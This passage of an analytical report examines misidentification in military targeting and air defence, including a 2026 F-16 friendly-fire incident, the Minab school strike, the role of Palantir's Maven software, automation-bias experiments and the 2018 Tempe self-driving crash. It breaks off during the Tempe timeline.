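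If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, the pilot may have made the final identification alone or with a controller on the radio, unlike the captain of a cruiser such as the Gettysburg, who relies on a room full of operators. Investigators would need to concentrate on what the pilot saw and heard. But a missing IFF reply or a wrong instruction from the ground could have led to the pilot's mistake, so "pilot error" would not be a full explanation.

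On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected off Oman, and a drone boat rescued him. JNS's *‘WSJ’: US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz* (2026) relays an early report that the Pentagon suspected an Iranian surface-to-air missile. The next day, Gordon's *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (2026) reported that another American fighter was believed to be responsible.

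*US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the New York Times then described a shot from a second F-16 as the leading theory and an Iranian missile as the alternative. According to *NYT*, a Russian-language summary by Argumenty i Fakty, the second F-16 may have aimed at an Iranian missile and locked on to the friendly jet by mistake. In that case, the pilot would have been right that a threat existed, but the weapon would have followed the wrong object. Hawley's later account of the 2003 Hornet shootdown is similar, except that the original target did not exist.

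The evidence so far is indirect. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* cites CNN's report that US intelligence detected no flashes on the ground and intercepted communications in which Iranian officials asked who had shot the jet down. A US official also told CNN that near misses between friendly forces had been "common" in the strait, because aircraft must get close to drones and missiles to stop them. Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* reports that Iran's military blamed a second F-16, citing its own air-defence data, and that the Mehr news agency withdrew a claim that Iranian forces had hit the jet. Iran gave up a chance to claim a victory, which makes its account somewhat more credible, but it also benefits from making the US military look incompetent.

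The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter jet* reports that, as of 6 December, investigators were still considering friendly fire and had not ruled out hostile fire or mechanical failure. They should be able to establish quickly whether the second F-16 returned with a missile missing. If it did, its recordings may show whether the pilot selected the wrong aircraft or the missile switched targets after launch.

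## The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. American targeting records still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, about ten years after it had become a school. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had only minutes to identify a moving aircraft, whereas the school was a fixed building that had been mislabelled for years, and several groups of people reviewed the target before anyone fired.

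The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The fullest account is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which the Los Angeles Times carried. Bloomberg's reporters interviewed officials directly involved in the inquiry, who spoke anonymously and said there were limits on what they could share. Outsiders can check the changes at the school against satellite images, but not the officials' account of decisions inside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which carried out the attack.

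### The number of dead

Nobody has produced a final count, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026), published less than two weeks after the strike, gives the highest figure, at least 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives two lower counts.

| Who gave the count | Dead | Children among them |
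|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators cited by Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most |
| Turse, 11 March | At least 175 | Not broken down |

The prosecutor's total is probably the most reliable of the Iranian figures, because it came with a breakdown. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers and seven parents among the dead. A United Nations fact-finding mission seems to have accepted a similar total. It attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. Bloomberg's figure of at least 123 children matches the independent count.

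In late November, Iran's mission to the UN repeated the larger death toll of 168 children and teachers, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*. The mission attributed the strike to two Tomahawk missiles, as Bloomberg does, but the other Tehran Times article says at least three missiles hit the school grounds.

### How the label outlived the base

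The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once been inside the base's perimeter, as Military Times describes it. Satellite images and the accounts of officials give a rough history of the site and of the American records about it:

| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | Part of the Guard's compound | A military site |
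| 2013–2016 | A wall appears between the building and the base | No change |
| 2016 | The school is open | No change |
| By 2017 | Separate walls and entrances are complete | No change |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings are visible from above | No change |
| 2019 | The school is in use | An analyst notes the changes in a separate system |
| February 2026 | The school is in use | The military label enters the targeting process |

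The school had a website and posted on social media. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the UN mission also pointed to the school's murals, signs and playgrounds, and said that the features identifying it as a school were public before the strike.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and, according to Bloomberg, logged remarks about them in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. The database therefore kept the old label for almost seven more years. The wording of the analyst's note is not public. It may have identified a school, or it may only have recorded new walls and entrances, which would have been a much weaker warning.

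People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that CENTCOM had created the coordinates using outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. This matches Bloomberg's account, although the two outlets may have used some of the same sources.

A later CNN report could change the explanation. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, said in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) that CNN had reported senior commanders bypassing database warnings that information about targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV has an obvious interest in that version, and its summary does not establish that any warning concerned the school. If one did, the software had already flagged the record as unreliable, and the main failure was the decision to strike anyway.

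### A deadline set by the attacker

The US government wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners sought strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's naval forces were high on CENTCOM's list. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, explains that diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the attack, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

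If they had four days and worked around the clock, they would have had to finish a target about every six minutes. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about an hour per target. That is long enough to look at a recent satellite image and search for the site's name, but only if someone is assigned to do it.

This time pressure was different from the kind that air-defence crews face. A Patriot crew that waited in 2003 risked letting a real missile destroy its radar. CENTCOM could have taken another day to check the school without risking an attack from it. Delaying the whole operation would have carried military risk, because Iran might have moved its forces or struck first. But planners could have left a doubtful site for a later day and lost the advantage of surprise against that site alone.

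More time might not have been enough. The targeting process, which the military calls the "kill chain", normally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, as well as "targeteers", who prepare targets for attack. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the site's military label stayed high throughout these reviews. But the reviewers apparently all started from the same database entry, so their agreement was weak evidence, like that of the three Patriot posts before the Hornet shootdown. The deadline explains why nobody caught the error in February, but the label had already gone uncorrected for almost a decade when there was no rush.

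CENTCOM had a team whose work might have exposed the mistake. After an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians because of a misidentification, the Biden administration built up units to reduce civilian harm. They mapped the civilians and civilian buildings around a target and looked for less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that staffing across several teams fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team was cut from ten people to one.

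Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the staff cuts and a decision to exclude the team from planning and operations, so restoring the staff alone would not have ensured a review. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not required. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

A review would have had a good chance of finding the school, because mapping a site's civilian surroundings means looking for the kind of evidence that was available in satellite images and online. It is harder to say whether the old team would have reached this site in time, since ten people sharing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each. One person could have checked only a small fraction of the list.

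### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, a military planning and targeting platform made by the data-analytics company Palantir, was central to the process. It combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, so that commanders can see them together and coordinate an operation. Military Times reports that Maven also classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, and that it used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications.

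In Bloomberg's account, CENTCOM's staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists, which includes judging how well each target serves the aims of the operation, had taken staff hours in past conflicts. Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Later reviews may have taken longer, and no published account gives the time anyone spent on the school.

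Learned software could have contributed to the strike in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others. An image classifier could have labelled the school a military building. No public evidence shows that this happened, although Maven has recognised objects less accurately than human analysts, according to the Pentagon's own data. The military label was already years old when it entered Maven, so the strike can be explained without a new image classification error.

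Software is more likely to have contributed by ranking the site. A program that searches for important Guard naval sites will tend to rank a building highly if its record lists it as one. But a human planner with the same record might have ranked it highly too, and the details of how the site reached the first-day list are not public. Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had supplied the stale data.

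The officials in the inquiry made a different criticism, that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why the staff expected this. If the officials are right, the staff probably took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. This differs from ordinary automation bias, because the staff were trusting the software to do a check it may never have done.

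Suppose that 50 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If the software does not check for stale records, none of the 1,000 gets a warning, and 5 per cent are wrong. If it catches 80 per cent of the stale records and never flags a good one, it flags 40, and ten of the remaining 960 are wrong, or about 1 per cent. A record with no warning looks the same on the screen in both cases, but the user has good reason to feel reassured only in the second.

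Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but said that military staff's understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contracts provide. Palantir's answer is therefore a reasonable description of its obligations, but it does not establish whether the company's training, displays or employees encouraged the staff's mistaken belief. Several former senior US officers work for Palantir. Some have high-level clearances and keep the software running at CENTCOM's headquarters in Florida, so they might have been able to notice the misunderstanding.

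After the strike, Palantir added to Maven the kind of check that some staff thought they already had. According to a person familiar with the work, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the check had already caught some anomalies.

This suggests that such a check was technically possible, and it looks like a sensible repair, but it might not have saved the school. Maven could have used the analyst's note only if it had access to the separate system that held it. Otherwise, the software would have had to recognise the school from images or public sources. Nobody has published how many stale records the new check finds, how many it misses or how often it flags a valid target. If false warnings are frequent, staff with another 1,000 targets to approve may stop reading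 the warnings.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has expanded its use of Maven. After the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo making it a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the military's budget and plans. He also used the memo to push every service to adopt Maven by September.

### The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry

The officials told Bloomberg that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had found what Turse describes as an American "targeting error". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, ordered a full investigation that month. As with the Vincennes, the officer who ordered the investigation commanded the forces that had fired. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says that investigators interviewed service members involved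 in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review.

President Trump's public statements did not follow these findings. He first blamed Iran. In June he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Cooper promised Congress transparency in May. Cooper also acknowledged, according to Shalev, that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

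Forty-six Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon about the software in March, and more than 120 House Democrats followed on 12 March. The House members asked whether AI, including Maven, had been used to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. If the officials' account is right, a plain yes or no to either question would be misleading. Maven helped put the site on the list, but the mistaken identification was older. People reviewed the target, but apparently none of them checked the label against anything except the record that contained it. It would be more useful to ask what evidence each reviewer looked at and when it had last been updated.

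In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September the officials were saying that the report had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation "remains ongoing". Both could be true if the report was waiting for senior approval. As of early December, the Pentagon had not published it.

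Another inquiry from the same war has progressed further. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a nearly 400-page Army report on an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. The Army has not published that report either, but it briefed at least three of the soldiers' families in mid-November, and CBS obtained a redacted copy. Although the facts of one attack on a single post may have been easier to establish than the history of a target record, investigators had the same nine months for both.

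### The UN mission and the question of recklessness

The UN Human Rights Council set up its fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022, before the war, to investigate abuses by the Iranian government. Its members are independent experts, chaired by the Bangladeshi lawyer Sara Hossain. Their September 2026 report covers Iran's killing of protesters as well as the two American strikes. It draws on interviews with 73 people, satellite images, photographs, videos and expert advice. The mission wrote to the US government three times without a reply, according to Shalev, so it had to judge the targeting process from outside.

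The mission applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof a criminal court requires. Hindustan Times notes that the 18-page report is not binding, though prosecutors could use it later. It made four main findings about Minab:

- American forces carried out the strike.
- The school building was the intended point of impact, so this was not a missile that missed the neighbouring base.
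- There was no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.
- The United States did not do everything feasible to confirm that the building was a military target, and the attack was therefore indiscriminate and a war crime.

The mission's second finding was that the United States acted recklessly, meaning that it knew of a serious risk and went ahead regardless. In the wording quoted by Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), American forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission did not find that planners knew children were inside the school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the building, which is accurate about where the missiles were meant to land but does not mean that planners knew about the children.

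The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In their published replies, they attacked the Human Rights Council and accused Iran of crimes but did not dispute particular facts about the school. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report. CENTCOM denied responsibility for the strike in Lamerd.

There is strong evidence that CENTCOM failed to verify the target, because signs of a school were visible for years and officials in the Pentagon's own inquiry concede this failure. It is harder to establish that CENTCOM was aware of the risk. An analyst's note in an unconnected system does not show that anyone who approved the strike had seen it. If reviewers had high confidence in the military label, as The New Indian Express reports, they may have been careless without suspecting that the building was civilian. But experienced planners know that old records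 become unreliable, and they chose to attack more than 1,000 sites at a pace that left little time to check.

CNN's report about the bypassed warnings is directly relevant here, because a commander who overrode a notice that the school's record was out of date would fit the mission's description of recklessness much better than one who saw only a confident label. Maven and the intelligence database may have logged which warnings appeared, who saw them and who dismissed them, and the Pentagon's investigators can ask for those logs.

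## What the investigations show about human oversight and design

The Vincennes crew misread data that the ship's system had recorded correctly, while the Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong. Some people have responded to these cases by proposing more human control over automated weapons, and others by proposing less. The remaining cases help to test both proposals.

| Case | Time available | Were the machine's data right? | Source of the false label | Missing independent check | Whom the inquiry blamed | What changed |
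|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979–80 | Up to 30 minutes | Sensors right, displays wrong | Test data, then a faulty chip | A software check on outgoing messages | Procedures and software (GAO) | Separate test centre; message checks |
| Vincennes, 1988 | 3 min 40 s | Yes, apart from a stray IFF reply | Operators | A second reading of the height | Chiefly Iran (Crowe) | Research on displays and stress |
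| Patriot, 2003 | Under 10 s to 1 min (Tornado) | No | Software | Valid IFF replies; other units' tracks | Transponder, software or training, depending on the inquiry | Limits on firing; training to question labels |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 43 s | Direction wrong, by Iran's account | Operator | An answer from the coordination centre | The launcher's crew | Unspecified measures |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | 1–2 min | IFF unreliable | Crew | Working IFF; word from the carrier | Mainly the captain | Software repairs; more training |
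| Minab, 2026 | Days | No, the record was years old | Targeting database | A fresh look at the site | Pentagon findings unpublished; a UN mission blamed the United States | A new check in Maven |

The times are only roughly comparable, because some start when a sensor detected the object and others when a person judged it a threat.

Both people and equipment contributed to the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. When the Vincennes findings leaked in 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the inquiry had blamed the crew for misreading the radar data. But the ship's equipment had also made a stray military IFF reply look as if it came from the airliner, and its large screens did not show altitude. Patriot's software misidentified the Tornado as a missile, but people had chosen the very broad criteria it used to identify missiles and had sent the battery into action before its communications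 equipment arrived.

The Vincennes crew acted on a label from a colleague, and the Patriot operators on one from software, without checking it against other evidence. NORAD is the only case in the table in which officers compared the warning with data that had not passed through the faulty equipment, and the only one in which nobody fired. The NORAD officers also had more time than an air-defence crew, but time alone was not enough. The reviewers of the Minab target had days and apparently consulted only the record that contained the error.

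### More control or less

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to have more control. Atherton, writing for Brookings, notes that the board expected future wars to combine missile and aircraft attacks, which it thought would require more human oversight. Hawley also wants operators to make a conscious decision to fire, but he calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns that a complacent supervisor provides only "the illusion of human judgment".

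The table gives little support for more human control if that only means giving people more authority. People made the decision to attack aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, at Minab and, by Iran's account, in the case of Flight 752. Before the Hornet shootdown, commanders had added a human step, but it failed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited, but they had no direct link to anyone who might have recognised the aircraft. In each case somebody could have stopped the attack, but lacked either the right information or a reason to look for it.

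Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, proposes using the extra control to wait, which he calls "tactical patience". Atherton explains that an automated platform could move closer to identify a target better, at the risk of losing the machine. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, and it might have saved the Super Hornet. But in both cases the people who fired thought a missile was coming at them or at ships they had to protect. Lewis's proposal is much easier to accept when no one on or near the platform is at risk.

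The Vincennes case suggests the opposite remedy, because the ship's data were more accurate than the crew's account of them. Hawley supports less human control in one situation, an attack by so many ballistic missiles that operators could not keep up. Operators who distrusted the system might then stop it from defending them. As in 2003, the value of human checks depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying among the missiles, so Hawley's position does not necessarily conflict with the Defense Science Board's view that harder battles need more oversight.

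Igor Cherepinsky, director of autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that when designers do not know how to automate something, they hand control back to a person who may have "zero chance of success". He wants to keep the person, alongside a computer that is always running, checks the person's actions against safe limits and hands tasks back only when the person is ready for them.

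The cases in the table are evidence against fully automatic firing. At NORAD, an automatic response would have bypassed the officers who caught the errors. In the Patriot, Flight 752 and Minab cases, the machine's information was wrong, so removing people would have removed the last chance to notice. The Vincennes's computer tracked the airliner accurately, but automatic firing might still not have spared it, because accurate tracking does not establish whose aircraft it is. Local orders were to assume that every track from Iran was an enemy. If someone had written that order into the ship's automatic rules, the computer could have fired at the airliner.

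Cherepinsky's idea of having a computer check the person is better. On the Vincennes, software could have warned the crew that the "F-14" was climbing when they reported that it was diving. Designers would have to decide whether such a check should warn people or overrule them, and passenger aircraft provide examples of both. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Georgetown University researchers Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), explains that Airbus uses "hard" limits, which stop a pilot from flying the aircraft outside its safe range, while Boeing uses "soft" limits, which a pilot can override. The paper concludes that both approaches work when the maker applies them consistently and explains them to pilots.

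A hard limit might prevent a weapon from firing at anything that returned a valid IFF reply. This resembles the safeguard Eyer described on Aegis, and it fails if the IFF equipment misses the reply. A soft limit would only warn the captain, who could still fire at a target whose transponder had been captured or copied, but could also ignore a correct warning. Either kind of limit is useful only if it relies on evidence that the original error has not affected.

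Such checks are easier to build in early than to add later. Hawley describes American weapons development as an "irreversible waterfall", in which officials fix the requirements first and leave most of the serious evaluation until the system is nearly finished. By then there is rarely time or money to redesign it. He argues that designers often have to find out by trial and error whether people and automation work well together, so they need to test prototypes with expert operators while the design can still change.

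### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The Georgetown study by Kahn and colleagues also compares how the US Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. The two systems offer much the same range of modes, from manual identification to automatic fire. The researchers argue that the services' own choices made Patriot crews inclined to trust the system and Aegis crews inclined to trust people:

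| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Set drills | A 1991 manual warned that IFF might be faulty |
| Main example | Two friendly jets shot down in 2003 | An airliner shot down in 1988 |

Because the services used similar technology, comparing them makes it easier to see the effect of training and procedures. But their missions differed, and each had very few accidents. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement. Breaking Defense reports that the batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was lost. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the Army already required human approval in at least one case, and the operator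 approved the mistaken engagement.

Kahn and colleagues also overstate the role of Aegis when they say that it identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. Fogarty's evidence shows that Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft with a civil transponder code, which a military aircraft could also have used, and that an operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The crew misread or ignored evidence that should have made them doubt the F-14 label, but they did not overrule a correct identification by the computer.

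The study appeared in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired on the Super Hornets. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), investigators found that people throughout the cruiser's chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes their finding of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The Navy's preference for human judgement evidently did not stop its crews from trusting faulty equipment.

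The 1991 manual suggests one reason. It warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send aircraft to investigate a contact that did not reply or, if time was short, to assume it was an enemy. A crew that followed this advice would treat a missing reply as a sign of danger when there was no time to check whether the equipment had failed.

Hawley recommends that air-defence units become more like "high-reliability organisations", which stay wary of small problems even when everything seems to be going well. He cites flight-deck operations on aircraft carriers as one example. The Truman's deployment shows how hard that reliability is to sustain. In the months after the shootdown, one of the carrier's jets rolled overboard during a sharp turn and another was lost when an arresting cable failed. Investigators attributed the second loss partly to poor maintenance, too few sailors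 and inadequate training.

### Experiments on trust in automated advice

Accident inquiries often conclude that operators trusted a machine too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by giving people the same task and changing only the advice they received. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

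Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

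People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge makes them more careful.

The curve is plausible, but it measures how often people changed their answers, not how often they made mistakes. Accepting a correct suggestion counted the same as accepting a wrong one. The average participant got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. AI background and the other factors in the statistical models also explained very little of the variation in who changed their answers.

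Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured errors directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. This part of the analysis used the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

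| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of AI trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful, because it covers only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap. The result probably understates the cadets' advantage, because they were right more often during practice and only someone who starts with the right answer can be swayed by a wrong AI.

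The researchers interpret the last row as "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but they seem to have counted nearly all the trials with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have included advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these, or about 260, but the analysis includes 516. The public sample shows the same pattern. The figure of about 45 per cent therefore seems to include many people who were already right, saw that the AI agreed and had no reason to change their answer.

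The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two. This supports Hawley's view that trust should depend on the situation, and suggests that telling trained operators how well a system has performed can affect how they use it.

The cadets responded much the same to an AI adviser as to a human analyst. In the nine-country study, people were most willing to follow a well-tested human. Some of what inquiries call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser who seems competent. That would help explain why the Vincennes crew believed one another as readily as the Patriot crews believed their software.

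Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its students, fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had answered three years earlier. The experiment could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gives no warning. Some of CENTCOM's staff may have made this mistake with Maven before the Minab strike.

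The advice in both studies was also wrong about half the time, so participants never experienced the long run of correct alarms that makes a real crew complacent. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has seen 100 correct alarms may therefore be more likely to accept a false one than these experiments suggest.

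Other evidence suggests that experiments can exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. Experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs showed much weaker bias or none. Air-defence crews have strong reason to check, but they may have only seconds to do so and no other source of information.

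None of these experiments reproduces a night watch, a gun battle or the fear of being hit. The Vincennes inquiry blamed stress for many of the crew's mistakes, but the Navy's later research programme, TADMUS, did not settle how much stress mattered. Rogers rejected stress as an explanation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home*. He agreed that his crew had made mistakes but said that no particular mistake had been critical to his decision.

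### Two captains and two standards

An inquiry's decision about whom to blame also depends on the standard it applies, and the US military judged the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg very differently. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe says that it was "only prudent" for Rogers to assume that the aircraft was connected with the gunboats until somebody proved otherwise. Crowe was defending the assumption and did not call firing the only prudent course. Carlucci defended the decision to fire, saying that Rogers "acted reasonably", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

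The Gettysburg investigators reached the opposite verdict on Hodges. TWZ quotes them as calling his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", while Breaking Defense and Task & Purpose have "reasonable" instead of "responsible". The difference does not change the verdict much.

Some facts favoured Rogers. He was fighting gunboats, and the aircraft had come from an airfield that Iranian fighters used. It did not answer warnings, and his adviser told him it was diving. Hodges fired at jets from his own group as they returned to a carrier whose controllers were in contact with them. But Hodges had less time and his IFF was failing, while consoles on Rogers's ship showed the aircraft's correct height.

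The standards applied to Rogers and Hodges differed more than the facts of their cases. Crowe asked whether Rogers had proof that the aircraft was harmless and said that such proof "never came". Investigators judged Hodges by all the information available to him and by whether he could have understood and dealt with the faults in his equipment and crew. Rogers would probably have failed that test too, because his ship's data contradicted the reported dive and one of his officers had suggested that the aircraft was an airliner. Hodges would have had a much better defence if investigators had judged him by what his team believed at the time, because the watch thought every friendly aircraft had landed.

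The later standard can hold a captain responsible for information that did not reach him in time. Specialists on the Sides had correctly identified the airliner's commercial transponder, but the U.S. Naval Institute reports that Carlson, the ship's captain, did not learn this until minutes after the shootdown.

Senior officials also had more reason to defend Rogers. According to a commentary in Stars and Stripes (1988), naval officers in the Gulf had been assured that Washington would not second-guess their decisions. Vice President George Bush, Crowe and the head of the Navy all publicly supported Rogers soon after the shootdown, when they knew few details. Crowe had therefore already taken a public position on the captain's conduct when he reviewed Fogarty's report. This is a good reason not to use the table's blame column to measure how far people or machines caused each accident, though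 it does not show that Crowe judged the evidence unfairly.

### The errors that crews caught

Six cases are too few to establish how often human oversight works. Five involve American forces, and much of the important evidence on Flight 752 and Minab remains secret. The cases were chosen because something went visibly wrong, and in all but the NORAD case, someone fired.

Suppose that software mislabels 1,000 friendly aircraft over several years and crews reject 990 of the labels. Investigators then examine ten shootdowns. In all ten, an operator accepted a false label, so human oversight seems to have failed every time, although it worked in 99 per cent of cases. If the crews had caught only 500 errors, there would be far more accidents, but each report might read much the same. To measure the value of oversight, researchers need to know what happened in four situations:

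| | Crew accepts the label | Crew rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| Software is wrong about a threat | Mistaken engagement, which investigators examine | Error caught, which often goes unrecorded |
| Software is right about a threat | Successful defence | Missed attacker, which investigators examine if it does damage |

Crews who reject more of a system's threat labels will catch more false ones, but they may also let more real attackers through. Accident reports on friendly fire leave out that risk. An assessment of the Vincennes should also include Iraq's 1987 attack on the Stark, because that attack is one reason American captains were so reluctant in 1988 to wait before firing.

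NORAD counted its alerts, but its totals left out the false messages its own computers created. The record for Patriot is less detailed. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991 but gives no number. He says specialists in human performance are very good at predicting the kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but very weak at predicting how many errors they will make or when.

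For Patriot in 2003, the public record covers three of the four situations for ballistic missiles. American crews engaged nine real missiles and one false one, and they fired at every real missile that threatened their defended areas. Nobody has published how many false missile labels they rejected, so it is unclear how effective a safeguard they were. Rejecting 99 would make them a strong safeguard that failed once, while rejecting none would make them hardly a safeguard at all.

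## Investigating an error made by a learned classifier

There is no public evidence that a learned classifier produced the false label in any of the six cases. The RAF board could examine the Patriot rule that labelled the Tornado a missile. A learned classifier instead separates "aircraft" from "missile" by a boundary that emerged from training, so investigators have no such rule to examine. They can probe the boundary by feeding in inputs and recording the labels, but they cannot test every combination, because even 30 inputs with ten possible values each make 10³⁰ combinations.

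### The Tempe crash of 2018

A useful civil example is the accident in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car under computer control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The software missed a real hazard, whereas the military systems reported threats that did not exist. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) notes that automated driving systems rely partly on machine learning.

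The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then used the label and the object's past positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
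| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
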